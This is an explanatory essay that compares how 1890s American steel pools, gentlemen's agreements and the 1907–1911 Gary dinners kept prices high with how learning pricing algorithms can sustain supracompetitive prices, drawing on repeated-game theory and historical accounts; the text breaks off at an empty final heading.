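# Price coordination among 1890s steel producers and among learning pricing algorithms: which mechanisms carry over

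## What is tacit collusion, and when can high prices sustain themselves?

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, because each expects the others to respond if it cuts its price. Economists first developed the theory for human managers in industries with few sellers. They have recently also applied it to software, after separately trained pricing programs charged high prices in simulations without being instructed to cooperate. American steel producers also kept prices high in the 1890s, but by very different means.

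The steel producers coordinated by talking to each other. Some formed pools, associations of independent companies that agreed on prices or on each member's share of output, usually enforced by fines, deposits or audits. Others relied on gentlemen's agreements, which were unwritten understandings on price with no organisation to run them and no penalty for breaking them. Producers could not take a member who broke an agreement to court. American law left many such contracts unenforceable before 1890 and made them illegal afterwards, as Levenstein (1996) notes in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, a study of the bromine cartel of the same period.

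A learning pricing algorithm is software that sets prices and adjusts its own rule based on the profits it observes. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online booksellers who each install one without knowing that the other has done so. Profits fall slightly at first, then prices rise, and both managers are very pleased with the software. This example is hypothetical, but field evidence is consistent with it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that mean margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. The programs in these cases do not communicate or make agreements with each other.

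### Competitive, monopoly and supracompetitive prices

In a simple example, two sellers offer an identical good that costs 10 per unit to make. At a price of p, buyers purchase 30 − p units per period, all from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charge 20, they sell 10 units in total at a margin of 10, for a joint profit of 100, or 50 each. No other price earns them more in total, so 20 is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. A price of 15 earns only 75 (15 units at a margin of 5), as does a price of 25 (5 units at a margin of 15).

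But at 20, either seller can charge 19.99, take every customer and nearly double its profit. Its rival can then charge 19.98, and so on. The undercutting stops at 10, because any lower price would mean selling at a loss. This is the competitive price. Each seller is doing the best it can against the other's current price, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Any higher price is supracompetitive.

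Competitive prices equal cost only because these two goods are identical. Where products differ, some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer, so sellers earn a margin without coordinating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives figures for the simulated market that many algorithm studies use: the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price is about 1.925. A price of 1.45 in that market would be 45 percent above cost but still below the competitive price.

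### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and enforceable promises

Collusion is explicit when sellers keep prices high through an understanding they reached by communicating, and tacit when they do so only by reacting to each other. A handshake agreement that keeps prices high is explicit collusion, and so is a contract that does the same, whether or not a court would enforce it.

A gentlemen's agreement that sellers reach by talking is therefore explicit collusion to economists, though people often call it tacit. Part of the confusion arises because lawyers classify collusion differently. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) distinguishes the terms by whether the sellers talk while setting up the arrangement or while running it.

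| Talk at the start | Talk while it runs | Economists' term | Lawyers' likely term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | Explicit collusion | Explicit collusion |
| Yes | No | Explicit collusion | Tacit agreement |
| No | No | Tacit collusion | Tacit coordination |

A gentlemen's agreement belongs in the middle row if its members agreed once and did not meet again, and in the top row if they kept meeting to adjust the price. Green and colleagues offer this as only one reading, and they warn that some courts and legal scholars use the words differently. Harrington's lecture slides, *Tacit Collusion* (2021), describe one such usage, in which a "tacit" agreement can be one that the firms made openly among themselves but of which the plaintiff has no direct evidence. From here on, "tacit" has only the economists' meaning.

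Harrington (2018) defines collusion as the strategies that produce a high price by rewarding a rival for keeping its price up and punishing it for cutting. A high price alone is therefore not collusion of either kind. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) distinguishes at least three phenomena called "algorithmic collusion", and only one of them involves rewards and punishments. Another arises when two sellers each estimate demand as if they had no competitor, an error that tends to push their prices up.

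### The tasks that any coordination has to solve

Levenstein and Suslow write in the reference entry *cartels* that an existing cartel faces three problems: coordination, cheating and entry. It helps to divide coordination and cheating into two tasks each, which makes five tasks for any group of sellers, whether or not they talk to each other.

- Settling on a price. This is harder than it sounds, because there is rarely just one. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, pointed out that buyers differ in the size and urgency of their orders, so that the most profitable arrangement is a whole schedule of prices.
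- Dividing the sales. At a common price somebody still has to get each order, and a seller with a small share has more to gain from undercutting.
- Noticing a price cut. Sellers can give discounts in private, or hide them in credit terms, freight or quality.
- Punishing the cut. A punishment here is a price cut by rivals that makes the earlier undercutting unprofitable.
- Coping with newcomers, whom the high price attracts and who have promised nobody anything.

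Stigler thought fixing market shares was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret discounts, since a seller who must hand back any sales above its quota has no reason to discount. But enforcing the shares through side payments and output records leaves evidence for prosecutors.

Most of the theory below concerns how firms notice and punish cheating, an emphasis that may not quite fit real cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed the case studies and concluded that cheating occasionally breaks cartels up, but that entry by new firms and the need to revise the agreement as conditions change are bigger challenges.

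### When a high price enforces itself

Sellers who cannot enforce a high price in court will keep it only if each earns more by doing so than by undercutting the others. This depends on how much they value future profit. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.8, a dollar next period is worth 80 cents now, and a dollar two periods away is worth 64 cents.

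The standard derivation, set out by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, goes as follows. Both sellers in the market above charge 20. Each understands that if anyone undercuts, both will charge 10 for ever after. A seller who keeps the price at 20 earns 50 in every period, which is worth

$$50 + 50\delta + 50\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{50}{1-\delta}.$$

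A seller who undercuts by a cent takes the whole market once, earns almost 100, and then earns nothing. Keeping the price is at least as profitable when 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 0.5.

With n equal sellers, each one's share of the joint profit π is π/n, while the prize for undercutting is still all of π. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge \pi, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

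If fifteen sellers split a profit of 100 equally, each gets 6.67, and a seller that undercuts the others multiplies its profit by fifteen for one period. The sellers can sustain the high price only if the discount factor δ is at least 14/15, or about 0.933. Adding sellers makes the price harder to sustain because each seller gains more by undercutting and has a smaller share of future profit to lose.

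Assuming that punishment lasts for ever simplifies the algebra, but a finite price war can also sustain a high price. Harrington calculates that if sellers care about the future almost as much as the present, the war must last more periods than the one-period gain from undercutting divided by the loss in each period of war. For two sellers this ratio is 50/50, or 1, so the war must last more than one period. For fifteen it is 93.3/6.67, or about 14, so the war must last more than fourteen. The table also converts each threshold into the highest interest rate per period at which sellers can sustain the price.

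| Equal sellers | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period | War must last more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 100% | 1 period |
| 3 | 0.667 | 50% | 2 periods |
| 5 | 0.800 | 25% | 4 periods |
| 15 | 0.933 | 7.1% | 14 periods |

The punishers must also be willing to carry out the threat. Here they are, because once everybody expects a price of 10, a seller who asks for more sells nothing. Harsher punishments, such as selling below cost for a while, can deter more, but they also hurt the punishers, who then need a reason to carry them out.

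The condition does not depend on the size of the profit. At a price of 15, the two sellers share a profit of 75 instead of 100, an undercutter takes 75 instead of 100, and the threshold is still 0.5. In this simple market, sellers patient enough to meet the threshold can sustain any price from 10 to 20, and less patient sellers can sustain none above 10. Ivaldi and colleagues note that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the example. In richer models, sellers can sustain gradually higher prices as their patience increases.

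A "period" is the time it takes rivals to respond, and its length affects whether a high price can last. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, fifteen sellers who set prices once a year have a discount factor of 0.909, and the high price collapses. If they revise prices every quarter, the factor is 0.976 and the high price holds. With hourly repricing by software, the factor is about 0.99999, which in theory is enough for some ninety thousand equal sellers to sustain a high price. Nobody expects that many sellers to manage it, so in fast markets something other than impatience must stop them.

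The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with the discount factors in computer simulations. Frick calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half-hour step implies a yearly factor on the order of 10⁻⁷⁷, which would make a firm far more impatient than any real business. The factor is a setting that makes the learning work, and it is a poor guide to how firms value next year's profit.

Real firms' patience seems to depend more on whether they expect to survive than on interest rates. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, while changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels.

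Other features of a market shift the threshold, and Ivaldi and colleagues derive several of them from the same two-seller model:

- If shares are unequal, the smallest seller decides the matter. With a share s of the sales it needs δ ≥ 1 − s, so a seller with a tenth of the market needs 0.9.
- If in each future period a newcomer turns up with probability μ and wipes out that period's profit, the threshold is 1/(2 − μ). At μ = 0.5 that is 0.667. As entry becomes certain it approaches 1, because sellers who are going to lose the profit anyway have nothing left to protect.
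- Swings in demand raise the threshold, since a boom makes the grab bigger while the punishment stays ordinary. When the cycle is predictable, the most dangerous moment is the start of a recession: sales are still high, and the profits that a price war would destroy are about to shrink.

### Hidden price cuts

The discussion so far has assumed that every seller sees every price. Stigler based his theory on the observation that in most industries they don't, and he treated enforcing a price agreement as essentially a problem of detection. Once rivals discover a discount, they match it, and the discounter loses its advantage.

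Secrecy makes collusion harder to sustain. If a seller can hide a price cut for T periods, it captures the whole market for that long before the price war begins, and the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to 0.5^(1/T), or about 0.89 when T is six.

Buyers largely determine how long a price cut stays hidden. If each discount has a 1 percent chance of reaching a rival's ears, a seller who gives it to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. Secret discounts therefore go to a few large buyers, and Stigler predicted that collusion would often work against small customers while failing against big ones. He expected it to work best against governments, which open sealed bids in public and read out every price. He expected it to do badly in trades like construction, where the important buyers keep changing and a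 lost order doesn't prove that a rival cut its price.

A seller who cannot see rivals' prices has to infer them from its own sales, which also fall when demand is weak. Green and Porter (1984) model this kind of problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Producers choose how much to make and see only the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. They hold output down as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. When the price drops below the trigger, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

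As a result, price wars happen even though nobody cheats. Each producer can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. They still start a price war, because if they did not respond to low prices, a producer could go unpunished for cheating, and somebody would start cheating.

A simplified version by the economist Jean Tirole, which Ivaldi and colleagues reproduce, shows what this costs. Two sellers see only their own sales, and with probability μ demand vanishes for a period. A seller with no sales cannot tell whether demand failed or its rival undercut it. The threshold becomes 1/(2(1 − μ)), so once demand fails half the time, no amount of patience is enough. In the market above, with δ = 0.9 and a 30 percent chance of failure, the shortest price war that deters cheating lasts four periods. Such wars destroy nearly half the profit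 the two sellers could have made if they could see each other's prices, which gives them a strong reason to set up audits or a trade association that collects figures.

Green and Porter also drew a lesson for policy, that recurrent price wars may be what keeps collusion going. Observers had usually read such wars as a sign that attempts at collusion were failing.

The historical record supports that only in part. Levenstein used bromine producers' letters and contracts to study the causes of six price wars between 1885 and 1914. The producers' cooperation did rest on threats of price wars, which they made openly. But only two of the six wars seem to have come from trouble in monitoring, and they lasted twelve and six weeks. The war of 1891–92 began with a public announcement and lasted 82 weeks, as producers fought over how to split the gains. In several other industries of the time, producers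 did discount secretly, and the price wars were simply collapses of cooperation.

Among the 81 modern cartels, those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. About a third of the cartels compensated members who sold less than their allocation, and these were less likely to break up. Cartels already in difficulty probably have more reason to retaliate, so retaliation may not have caused the breakups. Still, punishment seems more useful as a threat than as a regular practice.

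### Reaching a high price and keeping it

These conditions concern whether sellers can sustain a high price, not how they reach it. With δ above 0.5, the two sellers in the example could sustain a price of 14, 17.50 or 20, and charging 10 for ever is also an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory offers little guidance on which of these outcomes an industry will settle on, or whether it will settle on a collusive one at all. Green and Porter wrote in a footnote that a trigger price and a price war of fixed length could conceivably arise without discussion, but they assumed an explicit agreement at the start because the scheme is complex.

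Talking is the obvious way to fill this gap, and Green and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate how much it might raise prices. Two petrol stations on opposite corners buy fuel at 2 dollars a gallon, and their joint profit would be highest at a price between 2.90 and 3.00. Each can see the other's posted price but not its loyalty rebates or other hidden inducements. Without ever talking, they might reach 2.10. One initial conversation, in which they agree not to offer the inducements, might get them to 2.15, and regular phone calls might get them to 3.00. Real station owners in Quebec and Ontario did phone each other to agree on prices and the timing of increases, at some legal risk, which suggests that watching each other's posted prices did not raise prices as much as they wanted.

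Sellers can gradually raise prices without talking to each other. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, models firms that share only the understanding that they will at least match any price increase. They don't know who should raise prices first or how high. Prices rise in the model but level off below the best price the firms could have sustained with a full agreement.

The steel producers could meet to agree on a price, and most of their difficulties came afterward. Pricing programs instead reach a price by trial and error, and the no-undercutting condition doesn't explain why that price should be 20 rather than 14.

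## How did the steel pools of the 1890s work, and why did most of them break?

American steel producers of the 1890s formed pools in four products: rails, beams for buildings, wire nails, and billets, the half-finished bars that mills rolled into final shapes. Within each product, buyers could hardly tell one producer's goods from another's. Most of the pools collapsed within a few years, some within months. The rail makers did best, setting prices together for most of the period from 1887 to 1904. Ripley's *Trusts, Pools and Corporations* (1905) reprinted detailed accounts from the time by Charles Edgerton (1897), on the nail pool, and Wallace Belcher (1904), on the other three.

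### Why producers feared a price war

Lamoreaux's *The Competitive Behavior of Small Versus Large Firms* traces the pools to the high fixed costs of large mills, which used expensive machinery and often carried out several stages of production themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mill pays $600,000 a year in interest, taxes and salaries whether or not it runs, plus $12 a ton for material, labour and fuel. A ton costs $18 at the mill's full output of 100,000 tons and $24 at half that output. If the price drops to $15, the mill loses $600,000 a year if it closes but only $300,000 if it runs full. It therefore keeps running and, like its rivals, will cut its price further to get enough orders to stay full.

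In an 1888 letter to a trade bulletin, three beam makers wrote that competition is keenest when the price more than covers running costs but not fixed ones, because each producer is then in a "life-or-death struggle to reduce the inevitable loss". They were defending their own collusion, so they had reason to exaggerate, but prices did behave roughly as they described. Because one firm's steel was as good as another's, the lowest quote tended to set the price for everyone, especially in bad times. Lamoreaux calculates that between 1891 and 1894 the weekly standard deviation of billet prices averaged 17 cents a ton in rising markets and only 9 cents in falling ones. For a single grade of pig iron, a cheaper product that makers sold under brand names, it was still 16 cents in falling markets.

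Spare capacity also strained the pools. Nail makers expanded their capacity by a third between 1892 and 1894, just as a depression cut demand, and bankruptcies didn't remove the surplus. One major wire-nail company failed after the panic of 1893 and another withdrew, but new owners restarted both mills. "Plants don't die," one of the nail pool's organisers told Edgerton. A reorganised company had shed its old debts and could compete harder.

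### Quotas, fines and a single price list

In the usual arrangement, as Belcher describes it, each member's share of total output depended on the capacity and advantages of its plant. A member that produced more than its share paid a fine, and one that produced less received a bonus. Members often also put down a deposit, which they lost if they broke the rules. In the more elaborate pools, lawyers in New York, Pittsburgh or Chicago drew up the agreement and employed accountants to check the members' reports. By 1904 a single New York law firm was supervising thirty-nine associations in the metal trades.

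The deposits and fines took the place of court enforcement, as Ripley explains, but any member could still leave, so the majority had to treat the minority fairly. Other groups coordinated differently. The cast-iron pipe makers auctioned jobs among themselves and then submitted sham bids. The wire rod makers tried to form a pool but couldn't agree on terms, so they relied on an informal understanding instead.

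Freight complicated all of the pools. Steel is heavy, so if every mill had charged the same price at its own gate, each buyer would have saved money by choosing the nearest one. Producers avoided this by charging the price at a basing point, usually Pittsburgh, plus freight from there. In Belcher's example, steel plates cost $1.40 per hundred pounds in Pittsburgh and freight from there to Iowa was 35 cents, so a buyer in Iowa paid $1.75 whether the plates came from Chicago or Philadelphia.

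A mill closer to the buyer charged freight from Pittsburgh and kept the difference between that and the freight it actually paid. If the Chicago mill's real freight to Iowa was 15 cents (an invented figure), it cleared $1.60 on the sale, 20 cents more than a Pittsburgh mill would. In Pittsburgh it could charge only $1.40 and had to pay the freight out of that, so it had little reason to sell there. Belcher thought this prevented wasteful shipping. But a customer in Anderson, Indiana, paid freight from Pittsburgh even on nails bought from the mill in Anderson. The nail makers justified this by saying that their raw material came mostly from the Pittsburgh region, so a distant mill had already paid freight on its steel.

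The system also made agreement easier, because sellers could settle on one base price and use freight rates to calculate the price in each town, instead of negotiating every price separately. A seller who quoted less than the calculated price was plainly undercutting the others and could not use its location as an excuse.

### Rails: quotas in a year of collapsing demand

Fifteen rail makers formed their pool in August 1887. The written contract divided the expected tonnage among them and set a fine of $1.50 to $2.50 for each ton above a member's share. It did not mention prices, which the members agreed on informally. The fine was supposed to protect the price by making extra orders less profitable.

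The pool seems to have worked for several years. Lamoreaux reports a price of $30 a ton in the early 1890s. After the panic of 1893, the pool lowered it in steps to $22, then raised it to $28 in 1895. Actual prices always reached the new target within two months. But the agreement lapsed in 1893, and the members renewed it only after a sharp fight.

In 1896 the members expected to sell about 2.2 million tons but sold only 0.8 million. They also spent $1 million to buy off or subsidise outside companies, or about $1.25 for every ton sold. The shortfall upset the system of fines too. Belcher says that companies that had produced little and were counting on large bonuses found they owed penalties.

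That would happen if the quotas were percentages of what the whole industry actually sold, as his account suggests. Take a member with 8.25 percent of the business that made 100,000 tons. If the industry sold the expected 2.2 million tons, the member's quota would be 181,500 tons, and at $2 a ton it would expect a bonus of $163,000. Because the industry actually sold only 0.8 million tons, the quota was 66,000 tons and the member owed $68,000. Members in this position began to cut prices secretly, and the pool broke up in February 1897. Weak demand seems to have caused the cheating in rails, whereas in Green and Porter's model it sets off a price war even though nobody has cheated.

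### Billets: the fine that left $17.50

The billet makers formed the Bessemer Steel Association in April 1896. They divided an estimated 4.5 million tons of business among themselves, fined members $2 for each ton over their share and set the price at $21.50. Outside firms promptly took orders at $19.50, and some members also sold below the agreed price.

A member that sold a ton beyond its quota at the outsiders' price of $19.50 kept $17.50 after paying the $2 fine. When the pool collapsed that December, billets fell to $15, so the fined ton had brought in $2.50 more than an ordinary ton did afterwards. If running costs were no higher than $15 a ton, the fine would have had to exceed $4.50 to make the excess ton unprofitable on its own.

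Large members could avoid the $2-a-ton fine for overproduction by turning their billets into finished shapes before selling them. The agreement covered only Bessemer steel, and its high price encouraged producers using the rival open-hearth process to add 500,000 tons of capacity. About twenty new converters also started up outside the association. The association's guarantee fund held only $5,000, enough to pay the fine on 2,500 tons.

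The pool's timing was also bad. Edgerton notes that middlemen already held, or had contracts for, so many billets that the pool achieved only part of the price increase of $3 or more that it wanted.

### Beams: imports, and a member that wanted more

In 1890 eleven firms that made nine-tenths of the country's steel beams charged a pool price of $70 a ton. The next year foreign beams began to arrive at $46, and the pool agreed to cut its price to $56 to keep them out. The cut did not satisfy Andrew Carnegie's steel company in Pittsburgh, which had just finished a mill large enough to supply the entire national demand for beams and thought its quota too small. The price fell by $22 at once, and Boston merchants were left with 2,500 tons of imported beams that they could sell only at a loss.

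In the simple model of the previous section, the smallest seller is the most tempted to cheat, yet Carnegie was a large one. But that model assumes that a seller who breaks an agreement earns nothing afterwards. A company with a large new mill could expect to do well in open competition. If it expected to earn at least as much there as under its quota, no discount factor would have kept it in the pool. Belcher describes Carnegie as always alert to signs that an agreement was weakening, and ready to take orders at lower prices when it did.

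The beam makers tried again in 1896, but kept their price fixed while the market fell. In May 1897 the agreement broke and the price of beams fell by $12 a ton. Belcher blames the members for not seeing that a pool sometimes has to lower its price. Six firms formed a new pool in 1898 and renewed it every year, and Lamoreaux counts beams among the relatively successful branches.

### Wire nails: strict policing and easy entry

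The nail pool policed its members far more closely than the others. John H. Parks of Boston, who had already organised combinations in tacks, brought the manufacturers together in the spring of 1895. The pool fixed prices and output a month ahead and gave each mill a quota, which the mill could sell to another. It also worked out a standard cost of production for each place. Members paid everything they earned above that cost into a common fund, which they divided every month in proportion to their quotas.

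Under this rule, a mill gained little from an extra sale unless it hid the sale. The association therefore stationed an inspector in every mill, with the right to examine the machinery, the accounts and every letter sent or received.

The base price of a keg of nails rose from $0.85 at the start of May 1895 to $1.20 in June, $1.55 in July, $2.05 in August and $2.25 in September. Two further increases brought it to $2.55 in May 1896. Edgerton warns against concluding from these figures that the price tripled within a year, because the base price was only a starting point, to which manufacturers added an "extra" for each size of nail. Before the pool, the largest nails nominally sold at the base price, at a loss to any mill that bought its wire. But nobody could order them alone, because each order had to include enough small nails to bring the average extra to at least 60 cents. In July 1895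 the pool changed the list and put an extra of 50 cents on the large nails as well. Adding Edgerton's estimates of the average extra on a well-mixed order to the base price gives the price of a typical keg.

| | May 1895 | May 1896 |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | $0.85 | $2.55 |
| Average extra | $0.62 | $0.70 |
| Typical keg | $1.47 | $3.25 |

The price of a typical keg of nails rose about 2.2 times, which attracted newcomers. Anyone with $10,000 could become a nail manufacturer in six weeks, and a small factory was nearly as efficient as a large one. The pool paid outside owners of nail machines to leave them idle and paid machine builders to refuse outsiders' orders. Cut nails, the older type that wire nails had largely replaced, also became competitive again at these prices, so the pool had to help pay owners of cut-nail machines to keep them idle.

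Wholesalers received a rebate of ten cents a keg, payable after six months, if they bought nothing from outsiders and did not resell below the agreed price. By the time the price peaked, German and Belgian nails could have reached Boston or New York for 50 to 70 cents less than the pool charged, even after a 25 percent duty. But the risk that the pool would cut its price while the nails were at sea deterred importers, and only one large shipment ever came.

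Customers bought far fewer nails. Average production in 1895 was nearly 500,000 kegs a month. A trade journal estimated total sales of 90,000 kegs for June 1896, including 25,000 from firms outside the pool. However, a man with inside knowledge of the pool doubted that its members had ever sold fewer than 150,000 in a month. Builders put off repairs, and Edgerton thought many people refused to buy because they felt robbed.

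The members also cut prices without changing the official one. Berglund (1907), in *The United States Steel Corporation*, cites a trade-journal report that in the last months, while nails probably stayed at $2.55, prices of plain and barbed wire were "cut to ridiculous figures" to help sell the nails. In September 1896 Chicago wholesalers openly undercut the pool's price. The manufacturers stopped this in October, but the discounting resumed in November, and by about the 20th representatives of the pool's own mills were offering nails at $1.50. The association dissolved on 1 December, after eighteen months.

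It is not clear that the pool failed. Parks said that it had lasted longer than its most optimistic promoters expected and had been an unprecedented financial success. He was not neutral, but rough arithmetic partly supports him. If sales fell from 500,000 kegs a month to 150,000 while the price rose by $1.78, members came out ahead as long as they had previously earned less than 76 cents a keg above running costs. They almost certainly had earned less, because at May 1895 prices the steel billets and the keg cost about 78 cents, which left 69 cents of the $1.47 price before any labour or fuel. Payments to outsiders then used up much of the gain, especially towards the end.

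One member told Edgerton that a very high price had slowed entry. He said a rise of 15 cents would have persuaded outsiders that nails were a sound business, but a rise of $1.50 persuaded them that lunatics ran the pool and that it would soon collapse. By his account, there was hardly any new competition in the first year. Edgerton took the argument seriously. He thought the real choice was between a fair profit for two or three years and a very large one for six months or a year.

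### When a price cutter can book a year's orders

The previous section's condition for a self-enforcing price applies when a seller who undercuts the others wins one period's sales before they respond. Steel buyers often ordered much further ahead. When news of the nail pool spread in 1895, many wholesalers bought all the nails they expected to need for six months or more. A producer offering a secret discount could hope to sign up buyers for just as long.

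The condition is easy to extend. What follows is an illustration and does not use any pool's accounts. Let n equal sellers share a monthly profit of π, and suppose that a seller who cuts its price slightly can win m months of everybody's orders at once. It gains mπ, and after that competition removes all profit. Keeping to the agreed price is at least as profitable when

$$\frac{\pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge m\pi, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{mn}.$$

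At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.9921. The table gives the lowest factor at which the price holds.

| Orders a cutter can win at once | 15 sellers | 6 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9333 | 0.8333 |
| 6 months | 0.9889 | 0.9722 |
| 12 months | 0.9944 | 0.9861 |
| 24 months | 0.9972 | 0.9931 |

The threat of a price war is enough to keep fifteen sellers to their agreement when orders are monthly. It is not enough when orders are yearly, because the threshold is then 0.9944, above 0.9921. Fifteen sellers can sustain the agreement if each order covers no more than about eight months, while six sellers can do so up to about twenty-one months. The formula treats the whole year's profit as arriving on the day of signing, but spreading it over twelve months lowers the threshold for fifteen sellers only to 0.9943.

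Fines could remove the incentive to cut prices, provided the pool could collect them. With fifteen sellers and yearly orders, staying in the pool is worth about 8.4π and cutting the price 12π, so a fine has to be at least 3.6π. That is roughly a third of the 11.2π the cutter earns on orders beyond its own share. The fine can be smaller than this profit because the cutter also loses its share of future profits. This may be why the rail makers' fines were of some use although they were small beside a price of $28.

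By this test, the billet makers' $2 fine was not absurdly low either, if the profit on an excess ton was around $4.50. But the pool's larger members could escape the fine, and because outsiders were already selling at $19.50, a member that cheated had little future pool profit to lose.

### Why the rail pool outlasted the others

Berglund and Belcher attribute the rail pool's strength mainly to the small number of producers. Lamoreaux counts fourteen rail makers in 1887 and six in 1893. When the pool dissolved in 1897, Carnegie held 53.5 percent of the quota, Lackawanna 19 percent, Cambria, Bethlehem and Pennsylvania 8.25 percent each, and Maryland 2.75 percent. Each member therefore had only five rivals to watch. Rails were also a finished product that mills sold directly to the user, so a member could not escape its quota by turning rails into something else, as the billet makers did with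 billets.

New competitors also appeared more slowly. An official of the steel company Jones and Laughlin said that equipping a competitive steel plant took at least $20 or $30 million. That figure, from Berglund's 1907 book, may be high for the 1890s, but it is far above the $10,000 needed for a nail factory. Outside competition was still a problem for the rail pool, which spent $1 million on outsiders in 1896.

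Belcher and Berglund also stress moderate pricing. The rail makers lowered their price after 1893, and in 1902, when billets rose to $32, they kept rails at $28. Belcher concludes that no pool can last unless its price is reasonable, because high profits always draw in new capital. Moderation probably did help, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the small number of producers. By 1902 the new United States Steel Corporation had the most influence over the pool, and it favoured steady prices for reasons of its own. Even this pool's members evaded the agreement in the slump of 1904, when they kept the official rail price but gave buyers cheap bolts, spikes and angle bars.

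The rail pool did break, in 1893 and again in 1897, but its members could start again more easily than those of other pools. Lamoreaux dates the return of peace to 1898, and Belcher dates the new pool to 1899. By contrast, Edgerton expected the nail makers to need several years to regain control of their market, because their high prices had led to the building of hundreds of new machines, many of which were now idle but could start at a week's notice. Before then, mergers had put about four-fifths of American nail production under one company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust petition, *United States of America vs. United States Steel Corporation and Others* (1911).

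## What kept unwritten price pledges in force when there was no penalty?

The steel pools had fines, deposits and inspectors, but most still broke down. Producers also made price pledges that carried no penalty. In 1911 and 1912, a committee of the House of Representatives investigated the United States Steel Corporation, formed in 1901 by a merger of the largest producers. According to the usual summary of its findings, the committee distinguished two kinds of loose association among the iron and steel makers of the 1890s. Pools had an organisation and forfeits, while gentlemen's agreements relied entirely on members keeping their informal pledges.

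Jones (1921), in *The Trust Problem in the United States*, instead counts the gentlemen's agreement as the loosest of six types of pool. He writes that every branch of the iron and steel industry had such agreements at one time or another, but that they rarely succeeded because there was nearly always at least one "black sheep". *Industrial combinations and trusts*, a collection of documents, uses the term even more loosely. Its editor calls the pool itself "primarily only a gentlemen's agreement", because no court would enforce it. A writer of the period who mentions a gentlemen's agreement may therefore mean an arrangement with fines.

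### The thin record of the 1890s

Edgerton mentions a "good understanding" in 1895 among the makers of billets, rods and wire, who then had no formal combination. He says little about how it worked. The billet makers formed their pool the next year, presumably because they thought the understanding was not enough.

The rail pool's informal price agreement is a poor test of whether a pledge can hold without penalties, because the pool's fines on extra tonnage helped protect the agreement.

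Two examples cannot show how often such pledges held. An unwritten understanding leaves no contract or auditor's report, and after 1890 the members had a legal reason to keep quiet about it. Historians are more likely to hear of an understanding that collapsed in public or later became a pool than of one that worked for years. Jones's judgment that such pledges rarely succeeded is based on the known cases, so it may understate how often they held.

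### The Gary dinners of 1907–1911

Much better evidence survives from the following decade because government lawyers suing U.S. Steel questioned the industry's leading executives under oath. *The Gary Dinners and the Meaning of Concerted Action* (Page 2009) reconstructs the events from the trial record.

U.S. Steel controlled about two-thirds of American production when it was new, and for three years some of its subsidiaries stayed in the old pools. They posted bonds that they would lose if they broke the rules, and sent monthly reports to a commissioner. In 1904 the company's chairman, Elbert Gary, ordered them to leave because the pools were illegal. For some products, "statistical associations" replaced the pools until 1906. These kept the detailed reports but dropped the quotas and explicit price fixing. The steel executive Willis King testified that their members still agreed on what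 to charge, bound only by a moral obligation.

On 20 November 1907, during a financial panic, Gary gave a dinner at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York for executives whose companies made nine-tenths of the country's iron and steel. He urged them to keep calm, and some guests remembered him warning them not to drive prices down by chasing new orders. He also told them every company was free to charge what it liked. The guests then said whether they thought current prices were fair.

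Subcommittees for separate products, such as wire, plates and tin plate, did the detailed work. Members discussed the state of trade, and then each stated the price he intended to charge. These prices were usually identical. Gary believed that the law forbade only an exchange of promises, so nobody promised anything. Edwin Crawford, who ran a tin plate company, testified that members had a general understanding that they would charge what they had said. If a member found a reason to change his price, he would notify the others and they would meet again.

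Samuel Benner, of U.S. Steel's Carnegie subsidiary, said that everyone left these meetings relying on the others to keep to the announced prices. He agreed with the company's lawyer that this was a matter of faith and hope, not of promise and contract. When the government's lawyer asked whether a good deal of it was faith, Benner answered, "Mostly hope." He added that he and the larger and stronger companies had kept to the prices they announced.

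In economists' terms this was explicit collusion. Prices moved as follows.

| Date | Event | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1907 to mid-1908 | First dinners and committee meetings | Several finished products hold steady while ore and pig iron fall |
| Mid-1908 | Smaller producers undercut | The large producers announce lower prices together |
| February 1909 | Gary declares an "open market" | Prices fall and output rises |
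| October 1909 onwards | Dinners and meetings resume | Beams, plates and bars climb back to about their level before February |
| January 1911 | Demand is down to half of capacity | Speakers at a dinner oppose any cut |
| May and June 1911 | Republic Steel cuts the price of bars | U.S. Steel adjusts its own prices |

The timing suggests the dinners raised prices, but it doesn't show by how much. The evidence for the rise after October 1909 comes from the government, which was trying to prove its case, and changes in demand also moved prices in these years.

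One of the trial judges, Woolley, concluded that the pools, the statistical associations and the dinners had all been equally effective. If he was right, the producers gave up their bonds in 1904 without making their coordination less effective. He relied on testimony rather than a statistical comparison, but he had heard far more evidence than exists for any price understanding of the 1890s. His finding raises the question of what replaced the bonds.

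### Honour and the duty to give notice

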